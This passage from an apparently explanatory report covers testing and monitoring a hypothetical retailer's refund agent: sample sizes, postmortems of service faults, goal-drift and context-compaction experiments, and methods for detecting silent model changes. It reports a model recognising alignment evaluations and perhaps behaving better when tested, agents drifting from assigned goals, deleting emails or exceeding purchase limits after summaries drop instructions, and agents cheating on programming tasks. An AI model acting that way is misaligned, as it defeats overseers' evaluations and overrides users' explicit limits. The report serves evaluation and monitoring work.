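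After that, the retailer fixes the wording and switches to new conversations, as it did when testing the agreement. If it changes a criterion later, it regrades some earlier conversations under the new wording. Otherwise, it could mistake lower scores caused by a stricter rubric for a decline in the agent's performance.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the retailer tests the identity check in 300 independent runs and finds no violations. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is roughly the upper 95% confidence limit. For *n* runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

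If every request involves opening a record, a 1% failure rate over 10,000 monthly requests would mean 100 records opened without a check. Lowering the upper limit on that rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. No number of clean runs can prove that the agent never breaks the rule, so software that blocks the tool call until the customer passes the check is more useful than a longer test.

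The rule also works only if the runs are independent and resemble real requests. Three hundred runs could be 30 test cases repeated ten times, which would provide little evidence about how the agent handles other kinds of cases. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems tested on 40 groups of ten related tasks. Treating the 400 tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% for a method that accounted for the grouping.

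Small samples are also a problem when some runs fail. If the agent properly explains 47 of 50 refusals, its pass rate is 94%, but the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%, so it may still miss the 90% minimum. For larger samples, the margin is roughly:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of conversations. Measuring an 8% failure rate to within 2 points takes about 700 conversations, or a week of the retailer's grading. Comparing two versions takes more conversations. The retailer would need about 3,200 with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 8% and 10%.

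Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, to measure the consistency that customers expect. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of *k* independent runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Because pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged, it can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is still 90%. The retailer could send the tenth kind of request to an employee, but that wouldn't work for an agent that fails unpredictably on one request in ten.

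### Why scores before release may not hold afterwards

Even a large and carefully graded test covers only the conversations the retailer thought to include. Before release, another language model often plays the customer, using a script that includes the order number and the fault. Real customers may forget the order number, send a blurred photograph, leave halfway through or say things the scriptwriter didn't anticipate.

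Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. They use the AIME mathematics competition to show how convenient test material can mislead. Its problems use easy numbers because calculators aren't allowed, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles awkward ones. Unrepresentative cases can also make a system look worse than it is. Zhang, Wang and Lei deliberately generated many conversations of the kind their release check handled badly, and they expect the check to catch relatively more defects in ordinary traffic.

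The mix of cases alone can change the score. The retailer's test results implied a failure rate of 6.6% for the mix of requests it expected. If 70% of requests are in fact typical, 20% lack information, 8% fall near a limit and 2% are rare and costly, the same results imply 8.4%. That change in mix would be enough to explain the 8% failure rate at release, even if the agent was no worse at any kind of case than it had been in testing.

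Repeated testing on the same cases also makes the scores less reliable. Each time the developers fix a failed case and rerun the set, the agent becomes better suited to those particular cases. The retailer can keep some cases hidden from the developers and use them only for the final test.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance when it has an opportunity to break rules. This doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result, and a routine conversation about a kettle may arouse less suspicion. But if a model follows rules more carefully when it suspects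 a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with customers.

The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests with the personal details removed. It can also release the agent to a small share of customers first, have people grade a random sample of those conversations with the same rubric, and compare the results with the test scores for each kind of case. If the agent passes 96% of typical requests in tests but only 88% with customers, a different mix of cases can't explain the gap. The test cases may have been too easy, the simulated customers too cooperative, or the agent more careful under test. Replaying the failed live requests in the test environment would help narrow this down. If the agent handles them correctly there, it may be responding to a difference between the two settings.

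## Do deployed agents deteriorate slowly, and why?

A language model doesn't wear out, so if a deployed agent gets worse, something has changed, either in the agent and the systems that run it or in the requests it receives.

Companies have published good evidence of agents getting worse after someone changed something, and researchers have shown agents losing track of their instructions within one long session. The evidence for slow decline over months of ordinary use is much weaker.

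### Records from live systems

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, attributes this to three faults in the systems that serve the model to users. On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread traffic between servers, which unintentionally made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

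Abrupt changes that became apparent slowly looked to users like about a month of uneven decline. Some users got long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so test scores barely moved, and the evaluations were also noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints increased sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with a routine traffic change.

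The first fault was hard to detect, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a test of 1,000 tasks normally has a 90% success rate. If 0.8% of tasks reach the wrong server and all of them fail, the rate drops to about 89.3%, which is within the test's margin of error of nearly 2 points either way. A test that runs on separate servers wouldn't show the drop at all. The company has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

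A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), concerns the company's programming agent and again describes three step changes.

| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The default level of reasoning effort went from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March | Software meant to delete old reasoning once, after an idle hour, deleted it at every later turn | 10 April |
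| 16 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad decline. The second change also made the agent deteriorate gradually within a session. As the agent worked, it lost more and more of the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

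Anthropic had tested the new length limits for several weeks without finding any harm. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they removed the instructions line by line and used a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff had been using different versions of the product from the public's. It also describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but her audit suggests that monitoring should cover how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds.

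The closest thing to a live record of gradual change comes from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began after users complained of declining quality, although the team's own usage and main product metrics showed no immediate sign of it. The investigators found no single large fault, but a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a summary. Their evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session. Users were also connecting more tools to the agent.

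A similar trend could raise the refund agent's failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent fails in 6% of ordinary conversations and 16% of those that the software has summarised. If the software summarises a fifth of all conversations, the overall failure rate is 8%. If disputes get longer over the autumn and that share rises to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 10%.

Tibo doesn't say how much compaction contributed to the complaints. The team also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and fixed a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Some users said tasks were taking longer, although the servers had become faster. Both may be true, because in a few of these users' sessions the agent was retrying tasks with ever longer time limits.

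These accounts probably under-represent slow decline. Companies investigate when many users complain at once, and programmers are better able than most users to notice that a tool has changed. Most of the retailer's customers ask for a refund once or twice a year and have nothing to compare the agent with.

### Experiments on goal drift

Many things change at once in live traffic, so experiments are better at isolating causes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions set a goal of either maximising profit or minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. The simulation then pushed the agent towards the other goal with news of rivals' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. No message explicitly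 told the agent to change its goal. Once an agent had strayed, it also received news articles praising its strategy.

The drift score measures how much this pressure lowers the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and the maximum is 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

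Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after pursuing another. In a second test, they first sought profit as a temporary step for up to 64 simulated quarters, then had to switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but it failed to sell a few old ones in the hardest conditions. The other agents were also worse at undoing earlier decisions than at avoiding new mistakes.

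Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the text caused the drift by replacing the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single word fragment. Drift was mostly much lower. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, drift rose with the number of examples. The agents seem to have been copying their own earlier behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. A refund agent might similarly approve a return that was too late if it had just approved ten eligible ones in the same conversation.

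Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In March 2026, *Inherited Goal Drift* reported drift at or near zero through 30 steps of pressure for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini still drifted.

The researchers then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept making its mistakes, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money to suit it, but kept the old holdings. Replacing a drifting agent's model may therefore not stop the drift if the new model reads the old one's history.

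The effect varied greatly with the setting. In a simulated emergency department, the instructions told agents to put insured patients first, and critically ill patients could die while waiting. An agent that moved the sickest patients forward was scored as drifting, because the score measures departure from instructions whether or not the instructions are good. Many people would prefer that agent to one that followed the instructions.

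### What summaries leave out

Compaction is necessary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the session nears that limit, the agent's software usually prompts a model to write the summary.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The compaction summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

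*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found much the same with seven models and nine tasks, including one with a $100 limit on purchases. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was visible, but after one compaction, violations rose to 30% on average. They occurred in 38% of cases where a model judge didn't find the rule in the summary, and in none where it did. Chen also edited summaries by hand for one model, which gave clearer evidence of cause than most findings about drift have. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never once it was put back.

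The model that wrote the summary affected rule-breaking more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. However, Chen deliberately made the compaction severe. As the permitted length of a summary fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still included the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Where a rule appears also matters. Chen found that violations rose by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule during the conversation, but did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many programs preserve in full. The refund agent's £100 limit is therefore fairly safe in a preserved system message, but the agent is much more likely to violate a customer's request not to send anything to an old address.

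Repeated summaries can lose more of an agent's instructions. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, repeatedly compacted the written rules and notes of 20 programming agents. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed three anti-cheating rules through long programming tasks and examined 44 real sessions between people and agents. The share of instructions that survived varied widely in these studies.

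| Study | What went through compaction | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One instruction in a long session, mostly with smaller models | 17% on average |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules in a programming task | About 69% after one round, 36% after ten |
| Salle and colleagues | Instructions from real users | 81% in the next summary |

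The last figure is the best guide to ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues built most of their test sessions by joining unrelated conversations and placing the instruction near the start, which makes it easy to lose. In the real sessions, summaries still lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, but only 6% of the requirements about what to build.

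A measure of task success can miss the loss of rules. Salle and colleagues found that more frequent compaction barely affected task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the agents were losing rules. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Losing a rule doesn't always cause a breach. In these runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

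Compaction can even help. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher on one set of data-analysis tasks with compaction than without it. But some weaker agents got stuck more often, and in one group, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. Ding and colleagues found that compaction didn't consistently undo the changes in manner that build up over long programming sessions, whereas a single exchange written to restore the model's usual manner did.

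### Does deviation keep growing?

People often assume that small deviations pile up as a conversation goes on. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that they can settle at a stable level instead. They had three open models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. They then fitted a line relating the change in this divergence to its current level, *D*:

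change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

If *b* is negative, *D* tends to move toward a stable level of −*a*/*b*. With *a* = 4 and *b* = −0.2, for example, the stable level is 20, so a *D* of 30 would fall by 2 on average at the next turn, and a *D* of 10 would rise by 2. For the smallest Llama model, the researchers estimated a stable level of 20.4, which fell to 17.6 when they reminded the model of its goal.

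The finding undermines the idea that decline is inevitable, but it is weak evidence about deployed agents because the models were playing customers in short conversations. Random noise also produces a negative *b*, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. The method could therefore miss a slow upward trend. A level can also be stable but unacceptable to compliance, for example if the refund agent settles at skipping one identity check in fifty.

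*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. On its tool-using task, all nine models fell from near-perfect success to near zero within 16 steps. The number of steps mattered more than the length of the text, and limiting the text that the model could see made the decline steeper. Sixteen steps can't be a general limit, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the investment experiment. Success on long tasks can also fall without any drift. An agent that has a constant 95% chance of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake will complete 16 steps only 44% of the time.

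Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose looking at how information passes from one turn to the next. Their first measure, closure, checks whether the next turn receives the same message that the previous turn sent. It would fail if a customer gave a delivery date and the retailer's software dropped it before the agent's next turn. The second measure estimates how much a message helps predict the reply, beyond what the previous message already reveals. This measure fell by 87% to 92% when the researchers replaced messages with others from the same conversation, so it responds to broken connections.

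Hafez and colleagues' measures haven't yet been shown to detect drift. The setup guaranteed that each message in their logs reached the next turn unchanged, so there were no failures for the closure measure to detect. All 58 conversations between a person and a language model came from one author. The researchers describe the measures as candidates, with no tested alarm threshold, false alarm rate or detection delay.

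### A simulated stability index

The most detailed proposal for measuring drift over months is the Agent Stability Index, which Rath introduced in January 2026. It combines twelve measures in four weighted groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
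| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools; their order; the values the agent passes to them |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people step in |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index is a weighted sum of the average score in each group of measures. It covers the latest 50 interactions and uses the first 20 as a baseline. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

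Rath projects from 847 simulated workflows that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when agents drift, but nobody observed this fall in deployed agents. The figures compare two groups of simulated systems, those with an index above 0.85 and those below 0.70, so they don't show one system declining over time. Some of the gap comes from how the index is defined, because it counts new errors and human interventions, and systems that score badly on those are likely to fail more often.

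The weights can also hide a serious problem. If the fourth group fell to zero while the other three stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and no alarm would go off, even though people might be stepping in constantly. Twenty interactions are very few for a baseline. With a failure rate of 8%, there is a 19% chance that they include no failures.

A more basic difficulty is that the index measures stability rather than quality. Suppose the retailer improves the refund agent so that it looks up the delivery date before answering and explains its refusals properly. Its answers and tool calls now differ from the baseline, so the scores for the first two groups drop to 0.6. The fourth drops to 0.8 because the explanations are longer. The agent works alone, so the retailer sets coordination to 1. The index is then 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is low enough to trigger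 an alarm. An agent that had treated customers badly in the same way since its first day would score close to 1.

A team could still use the index to decide where to look. The criteria from the agreed scenario are a better basis for deciding whether a change is for the worse.

### The causes and the evidence for them

Six causes come up repeatedly in this research. A seventh is faults in the provider's servers, which a company that rents its model can't inspect directly.

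| Cause | Direct evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Growing context | Experiments in which agents copy earlier behaviour | Many newer models resist it unless they inherit a bad history |
| Summarised memory | Experiments that remove and restore a rule; Codex evaluations | The size of the effect on live users |
| Self-written notes | Failures traced to particular entries in summaries | Records over months of use |
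| Changed tools | Experiments that vary what a tool returns | Measured effects in a live agent |
| Changed requests | None that isolates the effect in a live agent | The effect itself |
| Edits to instructions | A measured 3% drop from an edit to a live product | Whether small losses add up |

The most plausible cause of slow decline is the notes an agent writes for itself, because they persist between sessions. Suppose an employee approves a refund after 45 days because the courier lost the parcel, but the agent notes only that it refunded a 45-day-old order. It may later treat the exception as normal, give another late refund and note that too.

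Experiments support parts of this explanation. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its own summary. It couldn't distinguish entries that recorded facts from those the summarising model had inferred. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. It also cites evidence that when facts change, a memory that only adds notes can be worse than no memory. These findings don't show how quickly such errors would spread in a live refund service.

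The clearest evidence on changed tools is still Zhao and colleagues' experiment with search results. A new search tool would cause a sudden change, but adding a tool every few weeks could cause a gradual one. Tibo recommends using few tools, based on the Codex team's evaluations, but gives no figures for the tools' effect.

Of the possible causes of decline, changes in the requests have the weakest direct evidence, although the retailer's own test results imply that a harder mix of cases would be enough to raise its failure rate. The retailer should therefore compare failure rates within each kind of case before concluding that the agent has deteriorated.

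Edits to instructions are the easiest cause to trace because the retailer makes them itself and can date each one. Their effects can still add up unnoticed. Suppose four edits over a year each raise the refund agent's failure rate by half a percentage point, taking it from 8% to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, the retailer would need to grade about 47,000 conversations with each version, which would take well over a year per version at 100 a day. Detecting the combined 2-point increase takes only about 3,200 conversations per version, so the retailer would do better to keep the original instructions and compare each new version with them as well as with the previous one.

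## How can users tell that the underlying model has changed?

The retailer knows when it edited the refund agent's instructions, but the provider may not announce changes to the model. As an invented example, suppose three unannounced updates between September and December raise the failure rate from 8% to 8.7%, then 9.3%, then 10%. On a chart of monthly averages, this would look like gradual drift. The retailer might respond by clearing the agent's memory when it should return to an earlier version of the model or adapt its instructions to the new one. A separate test of the model helps avoid this mistake because it leaves out the customers, tools and memory.

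### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The paper initially reported that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June. Press coverage of the result included Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

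But every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They think both versions were guessing and differed only in which answer they guessed.

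Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0%, which is too high for pure guessing, to 51.1%. The two groups probably disagree because they tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose composites at random, and more than half of those in their range are even. The March version also worked through the steps as instructed, while the June version usually gave only the answer, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to about four.

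Formatting explains another apparent decline. Between the March and June versions of GPT-4, the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With those marks removed, the share rose to 70%. The code had improved, but the model had stopped following the instruction to return only code, which would have broken software that relied on it. An agent that searched Wikipedia did better with the June version, answering 37.8% of questions correctly. It had answered only 1.2% correctly with the March version, partly because its software couldn't read the model's replies.

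A company that reruns fixed questions should choose questions with a balanced mix of correct answers and score format separately from content. It should also compare individual answers, because corrected mistakes can offset new ones in the total score. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell by about four points between the March and June versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some changes are random variation. Two runs of the same version of GPT-3.5 differed on 2.8% of answers to an opinion survey in March and 7.0% in June, whereas 27% of answers changed between March and June.

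OpenAI offered the two versions under different names, so the study shows how much an update can change but not how often providers make silent updates. Finding that out requires frequent testing, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. One project that tested five models four times a day closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since developed cheaper tests that look for any change in a model's output, whether or not it affects quality.

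### Comparing text statistics

One approach needs only the text that the model returns. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. For each text, they measured features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They then compared batches with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

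D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For word count, F₁(x) is the share of texts in the first batch with at most x words, and F₂(x) is the same share in the second. If 40% of the old texts and 52% of the new ones have at most 50 words, the gap at that point is 0.12. D is the largest gap at any length. The test estimates how likely a gap that large would be if the same model had written both batches.

To find the smallest detectable change, the researchers mixed texts from two OpenAI models in different proportions. Word count was the most sensitive single feature. With 11,000 texts per batch, it distinguished 97% of batch pairs whose proportions differed by three percentage points, but none that differed by two. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% of pairs that differed by two points and none that differed by one.

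Such large batches are expensive to generate. The two models' sets of 22,000 texts contained about 2.4 and 6.2 million tokens, so at $12 per million output tokens, one batch would cost roughly $30 to $75. Testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Dima and colleagues therefore divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

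The method can also detect changed instructions, although it can't identify the cause of a change. When the researchers told Llama 3 to ignore a statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model, its book reviews became measurably less positive. Oddly, telling it to ignore a statement that it was the "brightest and happiest" had the same effect.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could choose. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Users can use these log probabilities to detect a change in the model long before its answers change.

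Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the leading candidates. The numbers vary even when the model hasn't changed, because providers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. The researchers therefore take several samples from each of two periods and compare the averages:

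S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of candidate tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the first and second periods. With two candidates, if the average for "Hello" falls from −0.40 to −0.46 and the average for "Hi" rises from −1.30 to −1.20, S is (0.06 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.08.

A permutation test then checks whether 0.08 is unusually large. A program pools the ten samples from each period, splits the 20 at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates S. It repeats the split and recalculation many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an S of at least 0.08, chance is an unlikely explanation.

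To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are trained further (fine-tuned) on between 1 and 512 conversations, with one training step per conversation. Others have some of the model's weights removed or random noise added to them. The researchers applied TinyChange to five models with up to 8 billion weights, making 290 versions.

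Each method was evaluated by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

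The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of the cheaper alternative. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap. Its advantage was clearer for small changes, where it reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions were reliable only once about one in 16 had been removed. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that alters the model much less per step.

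Many users can't use this method because it needs log probabilities. The researchers tried 710 working endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model, and only 23% returned log probabilities. The method also looks at only one token, so it can miss some changes, such as an adjustment that only makes long answers end sooner.

### Asking questions on which the model is nearly undecided

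A third method is similarly sensitive but needs only the model's text output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses, to zero, so the model should always pick the most probable token. When tokens are nearly tied, small variations in the calculation can still change which one it picks. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and one of the answers then stops appearing.

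To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those whose answers vary between repeats. They sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, then three times each at every later check. For each prompt, they calculate the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the baseline and new frequencies of each answer. If the baseline is half "yes" and half "no" and all three new answers are "yes", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5.

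Three identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give them a quarter of the time. If the answers are independent, the probability of this happening on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The researchers therefore average the distance over several prompts.

On a version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. For a single step of fine-tuning, the new method's AUC was 0.87. The method needs a suitable endpoint. A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs on 78% of them, and the method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

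Both of these cheap methods are designed to detect changes that affect every request. If a provider sends 2% of requests to a different model, a handful of samples will probably miss it, but Dima and colleagues' large batches might reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another test for substituted models, treats such partial substitution as the hard case.

### What the tests found on live services

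Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sampled 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' weights, but each provider decides how to run them, so what users get can still change. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations, so they may have missed the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

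Using border inputs, the second team found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study. The second team chose mostly cheap endpoints and used a different threshold, so the higher rate doesn't mean that changes are becoming more common. One of the eight changes matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

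An alert may also have a smaller cause, such as a hardware change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly compares an endpoint's answers to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 short requests each time. After one alert, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to different hardware because a machine had failed. In November 2025, almost every check of the model Kimi K2 at another provider, DeepInfra, registered a change, while the same model remained stable at its developer, Moonshot. A test that alerts every time is of little use, so the retailer should watch an endpoint for a few weeks before relying on alerts about it.

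### Changed models and worse agents

None of these tests measures whether the model has become better or worse at handling refunds. Fine-tuning that shifts the probabilities after "x" might not change any refund decision.

Agents can also get worse while the model stays the same. As Willison (2026) stresses, the faults that made Anthropic's programming agent worse were in the software around the models, so a probe sent directly to the models would probably have missed them.

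A provider can also add hidden instructions without replacing the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, gave five small models different system messages and found that two text-based tests wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of comparisons. Their own test, which offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks, wrongly reported a different model in only 7%. It takes about 1,000 requests, costing less than $1. This test better suits someone who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but the retailer would also want to know about hidden instructions, which could change how the agent treats customers.

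### Pairing a probe with the retailer's own test cases

The hypothetical retailer could run two tests. The first is an hourly probe that sends the same short prompts to the model, without the agent's instructions, tools or memory. If the provider returns log probabilities, the retailer uses those. Otherwise, it looks for border inputs. The second test is a fixed set of 400 refund cases, which the retailer runs through the whole agent every month and after every alert from the probe.

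| | Refund cases no worse | Refund cases worse |
|---|---|---|
| No alert from the probe | If live failures are rising, check the requests, the stored memory and the grading | Check recent changes to instructions, tools and software |
| Alert from the probe | Record the date and keep the agent running | Rerun the cases with the earlier model, if it is still available |

Suppose the probe raises an alert. The retailer reruns the 400 cases and finds that 30 that used to pass now fail, while 12 that used to fail now pass. The pass rate has fallen by 4.5 percentage points, or 18 cases. If the agent were no worse, each of the 42 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur just under 1% of the time. This comparison assumes that the grading hasn't changed. A model judge may also have been updated, which is another reason to use code checks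 where possible.

The timing suggests that the new model version caused the extra failures, but someone may have edited a tool on the same day. If the provider still offers the earlier version, the retailer can run the cases on both with everything else unchanged. If the extra failures occur only with the new version, the retailer can stay on the old one while it adapts the instructions.

After each confirmed change, the probe needs a new baseline, or it will keep reporting the same change. But the refund cases should keep their baseline from release, so that several small declines can't add up unnoticed.

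## Which statistical methods detect a slow decline?

The retailer relies on the 100 live conversations it grades each day to detect problems with requests that its fixed test cases don't cover. Even when the agent hasn't changed, the number of failures varies by chance around 8 a day, so the retailer needs a rule for deciding when high counts warrant an investigation.

### False alarms and detection delay

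A rule that reacts to small rises will often react to chance, while a stricter rule lets a real decline go on for longer. Statisticians describe the first problem with the average run length (ARL), the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write it as:

ARL = E∞(N)

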